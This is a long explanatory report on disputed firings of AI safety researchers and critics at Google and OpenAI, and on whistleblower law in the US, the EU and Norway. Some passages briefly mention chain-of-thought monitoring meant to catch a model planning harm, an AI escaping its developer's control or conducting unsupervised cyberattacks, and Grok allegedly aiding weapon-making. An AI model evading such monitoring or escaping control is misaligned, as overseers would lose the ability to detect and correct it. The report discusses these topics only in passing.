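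The explanation that fits these cases best is how directly the criticism threatened the employer. Jones told O'Brien that the "core issue" lay in OpenAI's model, and Microsoft could answer the worst publicity by blocking a few prompts. Nanda signed a letter that was mostly about the industry and OpenAI. Whittaker and Stapleton challenged how Google's management used its power, and showed that they could get thousands of people to walk out. But this explanation was formed after looking at the outcomes, and a handful of cases at three companies could fit several other explanations equally well. Testing it would require finding employees who made damaging, specific disclosures about their own company's AI and stayed, and they have the most reason to keep their names secret.

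## Dismissals and the dispute over their cause

Google could answer Whittaker and Stapleton by saying that it often reorganises teams. A company that fires a critic usually gives a more specific reason. In the best-known AI cases, the company accused the critic of misconduct, such as leaking a document, copying files, discriminating against a colleague or opening someone else's email. The critic replies that the company fired them for their warning. Outsiders can rarely settle the dispute, because the evidence is in personnel files and message archives that the company controls and may have good reasons not to publish.

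Between December 2020 and October 2026, seven people at Google and OpenAI lost their jobs in disputes of this kind. In one case, the company and the worker disagree about whether the worker was dismissed.

### Timnit Gebru's disputed resignation from Google

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020, they and several colleagues inside and outside Google wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. Google was already using these text-predicting systems in its search engine, and they later made ChatGPT possible. The researchers warned that training such models used a lot of energy, that the models picked up racist and sexist language from the internet, and that the training data was too large for anyone to check. They also worried that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding.

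Google reviews its researchers' papers before publication. In November 2020, a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had criticised the paper. She wrote that if Google refused, she would work out a leaving date with the company. She also emailed an internal list for women in Google's research group, describing how the company had treated her and advising colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

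On 2 December, Google replied that it could not agree to her main conditions and was accepting her resignation, effective that day. It said it was acting so quickly because parts of her email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Google says Gebru resigned, while she says Google fired her. She had offered to leave only if Google refused her conditions, and on a date still to be agreed. Google then chose the date itself, citing her conduct as the reason. "Dismissal" is therefore more accurate than "resignation", although Google can fairly point to her offer to leave.

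Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, explained the company's objections to the paper in an email to staff. He wrote that reviewers had received it one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Within days, Platformer published his email and Gebru's message to the list. Gebru's former team replied that nearly half of Google's papers went to reviewers with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had checked his own papers only for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review.

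If those replies are right, Google held Gebru to a standard that it did not apply to many others. Outsiders seldom get such good evidence of unequal treatment, but it concerns only the paper. Google also objected to her email, which some employers would punish any manager for sending. The email was a complaint about diversity at the company, so firing her for it would still be retaliation, though not for a warning about AI.

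More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting against Gebru's treatment. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff on 9 December for the distrust her departure had caused and promised a review. In February 2021, Google announced new procedures for publishing research and handling senior staff departures, but did not publish the review's findings. Gebru later founded a research institute.

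### Margaret Mitchell and the copied files

Mitchell criticised Google openly after Gebru's departure. The news site Axios reported that she had used automated scripts to search her work messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. In January 2021, Google locked her account and said it had detected thousands of files being copied to external accounts. It fired her on 19 February, the day it announced the results of its review of Gebru's departure.

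Google said that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell replied that she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

Both accounts can be true. Employees who suspect discrimination will find most of the evidence on the company's own systems, and copying it may break a security rule that exists for good reasons. The company then has a real breach to act on, whatever its motive. Google's logs would show what Mitchell copied and where it went, but outsiders would also need to know whether Google had fired other people for copying similar files.

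### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the security memo

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The stated reason for the firings was that the two had leaked confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

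Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview that June that he had written a memo in 2023 about OpenAI's security, which he thought was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important technical secrets. He said he shared the memo with board members after a serious security incident, and the human resources department then gave him a formal warning.

The alleged leak was a different document, a set of ideas about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said that such sharing was normal at OpenAI and that he had first removed what he considered sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

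In *OpenAI #8* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI told him his case was "a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo. By that account, the leak alone would have led only to a second warning. Mowshowitz concluded that, if this was true, OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner for whistleblowing and had admitted it, and he had seen no denial at the time. The following month, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure.

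Nobody has published the memo, the shared document or any record of the conversation, so the only evidence for the most important statement in the case is the memory of one person with an interest in it. Managers might also have wanted Aschenbrenner gone because of his loyalties, regardless of the leak or the memo. The Decoder describes an internal power struggle and reports that he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman.

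### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

OpenAI fired Beiermeister, a senior safety executive and its vice-president for product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned setting that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The *Wall Street Journal* reported her dismissal on 10 February. According to the campaign group Demand Progress, which summarised the Journal's report in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), she had warned that the feature would harm users and that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough.

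OpenAI accused Beiermeister of sex discrimination and said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to the American radio station KFGO. Neither the complaint against her nor her written objections to adult mode are public.

Beiermeister's case is the hardest of the seven to assess. In the others, the company accuses the worker of breaking rules about information or process, and logs or documents could at least show what happened. Her case depends on how she treated a colleague, who has a right to complain and a right to privacy. OpenAI would have good reason to keep a sound complaint secret, but secrecy would also suit the company if the complaint was a pretext. It would help to know whether the colleague complained before or after Beiermeister objected to adult mode.

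### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026 have led to far more public statements than Beiermeister's, but OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks they mishandled.

Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model is monitorable if someone who reads this reasoning can tell what the model is doing and why, and safety researchers rely on it to catch a model that is planning something harmful. Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they published on 8 October. Korbak had investigated why OpenAI's Astra models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, was trying to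 get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable.

Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She helped lead its work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing", meaning slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for pacing. The three count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories.

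### Korbak's and Balesni's contact with outside evaluators

After the break-in, OpenAI let two outside AI safety organisations examine some of its internal records. They were METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni was involved in the company's own investigation.

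The outside investigators had little time and limited data. According to Nolan, they had six days of access. A September letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the agents' operation. METR published its report on 26 August, under a title that begins "Brief independent investigation", according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar.

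Korbak therefore had to help investigators whose access his employer was limiting, and he says OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. Someone in that position could easily have told METR more than OpenAI's managers wanted, but OpenAI could also easily have objected later to conversations it had accepted at the time.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that Korbak gave his account on X. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to Korbak, OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job.

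Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to NPR. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and he denies sharing any. In the letter, the three write that he discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

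This resembles Aschenbrenner's case. Both men say they removed the sensitive parts of a document before sending it out, but a researcher and a security team can disagree in good faith about which parts are sensitive.

In their letter, the three write that they acted "within the working norms of the time" and that they do not believe they went beyond the mandates of their jobs. They do not say that they followed every written rule, and people can follow an office's customs while breaking its policies. But if many of their colleagues acted the same way, OpenAI would need to explain why it fired only these three.

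METR could support or contradict much of Korbak's account, since it was the other party to the conversations. It declined to comment to NPR.

The researchers also deny being the source for an article about Astra in the news site The Information on 1 September. They say the article, about a technique that might make models harder to monitor, damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. OpenAI has not accused them of either leak in its published statements.

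### Wang and the executive's email

OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. Her explanation is the most detailed that any of the three has given:

1. OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox so that she could help with recruitment.
2. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it. The department did not do so, and she could not remove it herself.
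3. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own, without showing which inbox each one belonged to.
4. She opened a sensitive message by mistake.
5. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

If this is accurate, there should be a request to IT from before the incident and a message to the executive from just after it. Someone snooping would be unlikely to report it at once, unless she expected to be caught. Firing her for one accident that she reported herself would be harsh and would discourage other employees from reporting theirs.

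However, Wang's account covers only one incident, and OpenAI has not said how many of the repeated violations it alleges were hers.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI denied any retaliation in an internal memo on 7 October. An unnamed research leader praised the work of the three and wrote that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Two days later, the company said publicly that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It called the violations a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a summary of reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken but did not get a direct answer.

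OpenAI's explanation has been vague but fairly consistent, whereas a changing explanation is often a sign of a pretext. Its first statement, quoted by Nolan, referred to "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The complaint about Wang's use of email became public only a week later, but the word "accessing" fits it, so OpenAI does not seem to have invented that complaint in response to the letter.

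Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them privately that it fired them for their contact with outside safety groups. That is hard to reconcile with the company's public statements. OpenAI told Forlini about a pattern of misconduct but did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. However, it told NPR that the breaches went beyond work with an evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint.

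Employers often have sound reasons to say little about a dismissal. The details might harm the former employee, expose the company to a lawsuit or spread the information it wants to protect. OpenAI also needs secrecy, as Aschenbrenner argued in his memo. The company said that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI could still tell the three researchers in writing what each did wrong, as Balesni has publicly invited it to do.

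### Reactions among staff and in Congress

In their letter, the researchers warn that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they used to. Wang added that OpenAI was spreading vague rumours internally to discredit them. Forlini reports continuing controversy inside the company, but most of the evidence that staff are afraid comes from the three researchers. Employees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm their fear to a reporter.

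The firings could frighten people even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Safety staff who talk to METR need to know what they may say, and they can't learn that from a dismissal the company won't explain. In their letter, the three therefore ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, keep its promises to outside auditors, and keep its models monitorable. They do not ask for their jobs back or for an inquiry into their dismissal. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

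Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had already demanded information from OpenAI about the break-in in August. When news of the firings came out, he asked what the company was hiding and promised to demand transparency. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who contrasted Altman's calls to slow AI development with the firing of "the very people hired to keep us safe". None of the three had yet commented publicly, and nobody outside knew what information was in question, so these reactions are weak evidence about the cause.

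*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, makes a more careful case. In September, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. OpenAI's president then signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI fired the three employees for, as the article puts it, allegedly sharing information with evaluators. All three writers have a stake in the subject because they have either worked at a frontier AI company or help AI whistleblowers.

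OpenAI had made Korbak an official channel, so it would be awkward for the company to reply that it welcomes evaluators who come through official channels and punishes people who go round them. The distinction itself is sensible, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to private safety groups.

At the end of October, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models in place until there was independent oversight (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). There have been no prominent reports since then of a legal claim or a new job for Korbak, Wang or Balesni.

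### What the timing can show

A dismissal soon after an employee gives a warning suggests retaliation. This evidence is weaker if the employee gives warnings often, because a dismissal for any reason would then be likely to follow one closely.

Suppose an engineer raises one serious concern in two years, and the company fires her within a month. If the firing had nothing to do with the concern, the chance of it falling in that month is about 1 in 24. If we assume that a retaliating company would act within the month, the timing is 24 times as likely under retaliation as under coincidence. Someone who initially thought that 1 in 10 such dismissals was retaliation (odds of 1 to 9) should now put the odds at 24 to 9, a probability of about 73 per cent.

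Raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job, so almost any date on which OpenAI fired one would be soon after a warning. Suppose that a researcher raises a concern every two months. Half of all days then fall within a month after a concern, so a firing in that period is only twice as likely under retaliation as otherwise. The odds of retaliation rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18 per cent. The starting probability of 1 in 10 is invented, but the contrast would remain with any other.

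The calculation also assumes that a non-retaliatory firing is equally likely at any time, which probably wasn't true in 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face led to more warnings from staff and more contact with outsiders, and may also have made OpenAI more watchful about leaks. Several earlier events could have caused the firings, and those events point to different motives.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it could suggest |
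|---|---|---|
| July | AI company staff sign a letter calling for pacing, the term that Wang coined | Retaliation for speaking out, although 394 OpenAI employees signed |
| 26 August | METR publishes its report on the break-in | Retaliation for helping METR, or a real breach during the investigation |
| 1 September | The Information publishes its article on Astra | A hunt for the source of a leak |
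| September | All three researchers post on X about pacing or safety | Retaliation for speaking out |
| 12 September | Altman supports wider access for evaluators | No general hostility to evaluators, or a wish to control informal contact with them |

At least 391 OpenAI employees signed the letter on pacing and were not among the three the company fired, so supporting pacing can't have been enough on its own to get someone fired. This does not rule out retaliation for working closely with METR, which far fewer people did.

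News reports can also make events look closer together than they were. KFGO listed Beiermeister's firing and a researcher's resignation over advertising among alarms raised by three OpenAI employees in one week of February, but OpenAI had fired Beiermeister in January.

A long gap before a dismissal does not rule out retaliation. Aschenbrenner had shared his document about six months before OpenAI fired him for it. The company may have discovered the document late, or it may have gone looking for a reason to fire him. In the second case, the search could be retaliatory even if the breach was real.

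### Evidence that would separate retaliation from a real breach

The most useful comparison is with how the company treated employees who did the same thing but had not criticised it. Wang's dismissal looks ordinary if OpenAI fired everyone else who opened an executive's email without permission, but she has a strong case if it only warned them. Only Gebru's colleagues have been able to publish such a comparison, because many Google researchers had sent papers through the same review.

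Dated records are the next best evidence. An investigation that began before the whistleblower's warning can't have been a response to it. Emails in which managers approved a practice would undermine a later claim that it was misconduct, while an earlier written reprimand for the same conduct would support the employer's case.

| Person | Breach that the employer names | Comparison that would help | Record that would help |
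|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Late paper, unsuitable email to colleagues | Other late papers, and other managers' angry emails | Managers' messages between 19 November and 2 December 2020 |
| Mitchell | Copying confidential files | Others who copied similar files | Logs of the files and where she sent them |
| Aschenbrenner | Sharing a confidential document | Others who sent drafts to outside researchers | Notes of the meeting at which OpenAI fired him |
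| Beiermeister | Sex discrimination | Outcomes of similar complaints | Dates of the complaint and of her objections |
| Korbak | Mishandling information, including contact with METR by his account | Other staff who dealt with METR | Instructions for the investigation, and his messages to METR |
| Balesni | Mishandling information, including contact with safety groups by his account | Other staff who worked with those groups | Managers' approvals, and the material he shared |
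| Wang | Mishandling information, including opening an executive's email by her account | Others with leftover access to an inbox | Her requests to IT and her message to the executive |

Most of these records would contain private or secret information, so someone independent of the managers who made the decision would have to review them on the public's behalf. That reviewer would need the full file and interviews with both sides. Google reviewed Gebru's departure itself and did not publish what it found. OpenAI says it investigated Korbak, Wang and Balesni thoroughly, but Bot Mutiny found no report of any outside review.

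OpenAI has commissioned an outside review of a dismissal before. After its board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and then reinstated him, the company hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the decision. WilmerHale interviewed board members and executives and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the board had lost trust in Altman, but that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, which is less than outsiders would need. Still, the review shows that a company can let lawyers read confidential files about a dismissal and publish their conclusion without publishing the files.

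## Legal protection and the results of retaliation claims

OpenAI could decide whether to commission the WilmerHale review and how much of it to publish. A company has less control in a lawsuit, because each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. A dismissed worker may therefore get the personnel files and messages that outsiders lacked in the disputes at Google and OpenAI. But the worker usually needs a law that protected the warning, and existing laws do not clearly cover many AI safety warnings.

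### What a worker has to prove

California's law matters most here because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all have their headquarters there. Under the state's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, a claim has four stages:

1. The worker shows that they disclosed something the statute covers, to someone the statute names.
2. The worker shows that the employer knew or suspected this and then harmed them, for example by dismissal or demotion.
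3. The worker shows that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the harm. The standard is a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not.
4. The burden of proof then moves to the employer, which must show that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if the worker had never made the disclosure. Its evidence must be "clear and convincing", a much higher standard than the worker's.

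A contributing factor doesn't have to be the main reason. Suppose a company fires an engineer partly for copying files and partly for complaining about a product. The complaint contributed, so the company has to prove that it would have fired the engineer for the copying alone. Showing that the copying happened and broke a rule would not be enough, so evidence about how the company treated other people who copied files is important.

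An older test, which courts still use for many discrimination claims, is harder for the worker to meet. Once the worker has made an initial case, the employer only has to produce evidence of a legitimate reason for its action, and the worker must then prove that it is a pretext. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that judges should not use this test for claims under section 1102.5. Some federal whistleblower laws also use the contributing-factor test. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a worker suing under one of them does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

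Under section 98.6 of California's Labor Code, courts also presume retaliation if the employer acted within 90 days of the protected activity, although the employer can rebut the presumption. This is generous to safety researchers who raise concerns often. If a researcher raises one every two months, the presumption would apply whenever the company fired them, even though the timing would be weak evidence of the company's motive.

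### Which warnings the laws cover

No single American law protects all private-sector whistleblowers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, federal protection depends on the kind of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. New York is an exception. The table compares the laws that an AI worker is most likely to need.

| Law | What the worker may report | Who is protected | Who may receive the report |
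|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Fraud on shareholders and breaches of SEC rules | Mainly staff of publicly traded companies | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor |
| Defence contractor law (US) | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or misuse of a contract | Employees of defence contractors | Congress, an inspector general, certain other officials or a responsible manager |
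| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | A suspected violation of any law or regulation | Employees generally | A public body, or a manager or colleague able to deal with the problem |
| SB 53 (California) | A danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety rules | Staff responsible for the most serious safety risks at frontier developers | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague able to deal with the problem |
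| Whistleblower directive (EU) | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and others | The employer or a public authority, and sometimes the public |

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after the fraud at the energy company Enron, and it protects people who report accounting fraud better than people who report dangerous models. An AI worker could use it if a listed company told investors that a model had passed a safety test it had failed. The worker would have only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor.

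The Dodd-Frank Act also applies to private companies and offers double back pay. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells a manager first, as most AI whistleblowers do, can lose their job before the Act protects them.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" appears in both the law on defence contractors and the statute for government employees. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all won Defense Department contracts in 2025, so some of their employees may have more protection than most discussions of AI whistleblowing assume. It is unclear how a court would apply that law to a warning about a commercial chatbot. Congress has also been considering changes to the protection of contractors' staff, and Newsroom America lists a Senate bill on the subject, separate from the AI bills, among those before the House on 30 November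 2026.

### California's older law and SB 53

Section 1102.5 protects a worker who has reasonable cause to suspect a violation, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. It applies even when reporting problems is part of the worker's job. Without that rule, a company could argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was only doing their job and so was not protected. In 2023, the California Supreme Court decided that the law also protects a worker who reports a violation to a manager who already knows about it.

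Section 1102.5(b) refers to violations of statutes, rules and regulations, so a worker who believes that a model is lawful but dangerous would need another basis for a claim. Summaries sometimes miss this limit. For example, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, describes the statute as also covering threats to public health or safety.

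California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower protections cover employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests a product in their spare time, as Shane Jones did at Microsoft, might not qualify, and neither would an outside contractor who labels data. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group of people the law protects and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

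The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
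- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Most of the warnings described so far would not meet this standard, including Jones's about violent and sexualised images and Timnit Gebru's about biased language models. Mikita Balesni's and Tomek Korbak's work on detecting dangerous plans in a model's reasoning comes much closer, and a warning they gave their managers might qualify. Their conversations with METR would not, because METR is a private nonprofit and so is not on the list of recipients.

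SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the law's other rules, so Winshell's word "illusion" is still too strong. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking a published safety promise can therefore be illegal, and workers can then report it under section 1102.5 as well, an older law that protects employees even if they have no safety role. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that misdescribes alarming test results and releases the model anyway. An employee of such a company in California would now have a much better argument than when Bullock and Arnold wrote.

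SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and to send monthly updates to the person who made a report. If an employee sues for retaliation, the burden of proof shifts in the same way as under section 1102.5, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

### The European Union's directive

The EU adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, and each member state implements it through its own law. The directive covers breaches of EU law in fields including product safety, transport safety, consumer protection, privacy and the security of computer networks. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends this coverage to breaches of the act itself from August 2026. People who report a danger that breaks no EU rule may not be protected, although the directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules.

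A worker may go public if an earlier report to an authority produced no appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. A worker may also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or be unlikely to succeed. SB 53 has no comparable protection for talking to a journalist.

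The directive moves the burden of proof to the employer earlier than California does. Once workers show that they made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had properly justified grounds for its actions. Neither an employment contract nor an arbitration clause signed before the dispute can remove these rights.

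Heuking's *LAG Lower Saxony Dismisses Damages Claims of Two Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a German labour court dismissed two managers' claims for damages under the country's whistleblower act. Their employer was reportedly Volkswagen, and the court allowed a further appeal. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that workers in Europe can still lose such claims despite whistleblower protection laws.

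### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the defence bill

Neither of the two federal proposals specifically to protect AI whistleblowers had become law by early December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect workers who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill provides for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. It would also make arbitration clauses unenforceable in these disputes.

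Double back pay would help some whistleblowers much more than others. If a researcher earned $400,000 a year and could not find work for two years, the lost pay would be $800,000 and the award would be $1.6 million. A colleague who moved straight to a job at a rival company with the same salary would have little or no lost pay to double, even if the dismissal was just as unlawful.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed protections nearly identical to those in Grassley's original bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They praise the amendment for covering contractors as well as employees and for its remedies, which would be much the same as the original bill's. They also mention the Great American AI Act,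 a broader draft that includes whistleblower protections.

Congress had not finished the defence bill and could still drop an amendment before the final vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and was still in the form of a bill awaiting introduction. Until one of these proposals becomes law, American AI workers have to rely on the older statutes and SB 53. A new law would probably not help people who had already been fired.

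### Lukasz Krupski's cases against Tesla

Krupski's dispute with Tesla has gone further through the courts than any other claim described here. He was a service engineer in Norway, where he raised concerns about fire safety and later about Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot. Company files that he could open included thousands of customer complaints about cars accelerating or braking unexpectedly. According to AIWI's *Lukasz Krupski*, the case developed as follows:

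| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Krupski reports to the SEC and the US road safety regulator |
| December 2021 | Tesla dismisses him |
| 23 May 2023 | The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* begins publishing articles based on files he supplied |
| 1 June 2023 | Police search his home and seize almost all his electronic devices |
| July 2024 | A district court lifts an injunction that Tesla had obtained against him |
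| December 2024 | He wins his retaliation claim |
| End of 2025 | An appeal court rules for him on legal costs and on the data from the search |

Tesla went to court after *Handelsblatt* asked it for comment and the company identified Krupski as the source. A Norwegian court granted a temporary injunction in May 2023, which in effect stopped Krupski from sharing the files even with regulators. The court also held copies of the data from his devices while his lawyers argued that Tesla should not receive information about his disclosures.

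The injunction lasted for more than a year. On 12 July 2024, Buskerud District Court found that "Krupski's actions constitute legitimate whistleblowing", as quoted in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Norwegian court recognises Lukasz Krupski as a whistleblower* (2024). The court reasoned that he was entitled to go to the media because he had tried to raise the problems internally without success. It held that the injunction broke Norwegian employment law and violated his right to freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights.

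Krupski's lawyer, Kyrre Eggen, concluded more broadly that a company cannot use an injunction to silence a whistleblower on a matter of public interest, even if the whistleblower had no authority to access the data. Such a rule would be significant for the disputes at Google and OpenAI, where the companies cited breaches of information rules. But the July ruling was about whether Krupski could share information, not whether an employer may dismiss someone for taking it.

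The second ruling came that December, after an October hearing. The court found that Tesla had unlawfully retaliated against him and awarded him 150,000 Norwegian kroner (about £10,000) in damages. It also ordered Tesla to pay nearly 2 million kroner towards his legal costs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Lukasz Krupski wins retaliation case against Tesla*.

Carscoops reports that Tesla had called Krupski a "disgruntled former employee" and that he had sought a total of €250,000 for lost wages and emotional distress. He won around a twentieth of that, which was less than his lost earnings and pension, the main financial harm.

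The legal costs were about 13 times the damages. If Krupski had won the same damages but paid his own lawyers, he would have ended the case about 1.85 million kroner worse off. The order for costs paid for his lawyers but did not replace his wages.

In the appeal at the end of 2025, the court confirmed that Tesla had to pay Krupski's costs for challenging the injunction. It also ordered the company to delete information gathered in the search of his home and to cover the related legal costs. AIWI describes other disputes between Krupski and Tesla as continuing. It is not publicly clear whether Tesla has paid the damages or the costs. Krupski was unemployed when AIWI described his case and was still raising money for living and legal expenses.

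Norwegian law also helped Krupski win. Norway is not in the EU, and its own employment law protects reports of "censurable conditions", which include danger to life or health as well as illegal conduct. Once a worker gives reason to believe that retaliation took place, the employer has to show that it did not. Krupski also had records of specific complaints from drivers. An AI researcher warning about what a future model might do would have less evidence to present in court, even in Norway.

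### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX

Kim's case may become the first important American test of a retaliation claim about frontier AI safety. He was an engineer at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and is now president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. He sued xAI in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 9 June 2026. SpaceX is also a defendant because it bought xAI in February.

Everything known about the dispute comes from Kim's side. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that he repeatedly warned Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder who supervised him, and others at the company. Kim alleges that he complained in December 2024 about a lack of resources for safety. He says that in January and July 2025 he warned that Grok might help someone make a bomb or a biological weapon. He also says he told Ba that the model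 was biased against some racial groups.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed faulty code. Kim alleges that clumsy instructions meant to correct the model's supposed political bias caused the posts, and that the company ignored his advice to fix the underlying problem.

Ba fired Kim on 15 September, the week Kim planned to present his safety findings to xAI's leaders. Kim alleges that Ba made false accusations at the meeting and then withdrew them. He also quotes Ba as saying that "AI safety is useless" and that AI would "kill us all anyway". If colleagues confirm those remarks, the remarks would show that Ba was hostile to Kim's views, but not necessarily that this was why he fired him.

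Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment. No news reports have carried a public defence from either company or mentioned a ruling. Little can be inferred from their silence in June, since companies often wait to answer in court.

Kim makes five legal claims, including claims under sections 1102.5 and 98.6. The section 98.6 claim should let him use the 90-day presumption, because the warning he says he gave in July came less than 90 days before his dismissal. He probably cannot use SB 53, which took effect more than three months after xAI fired him.

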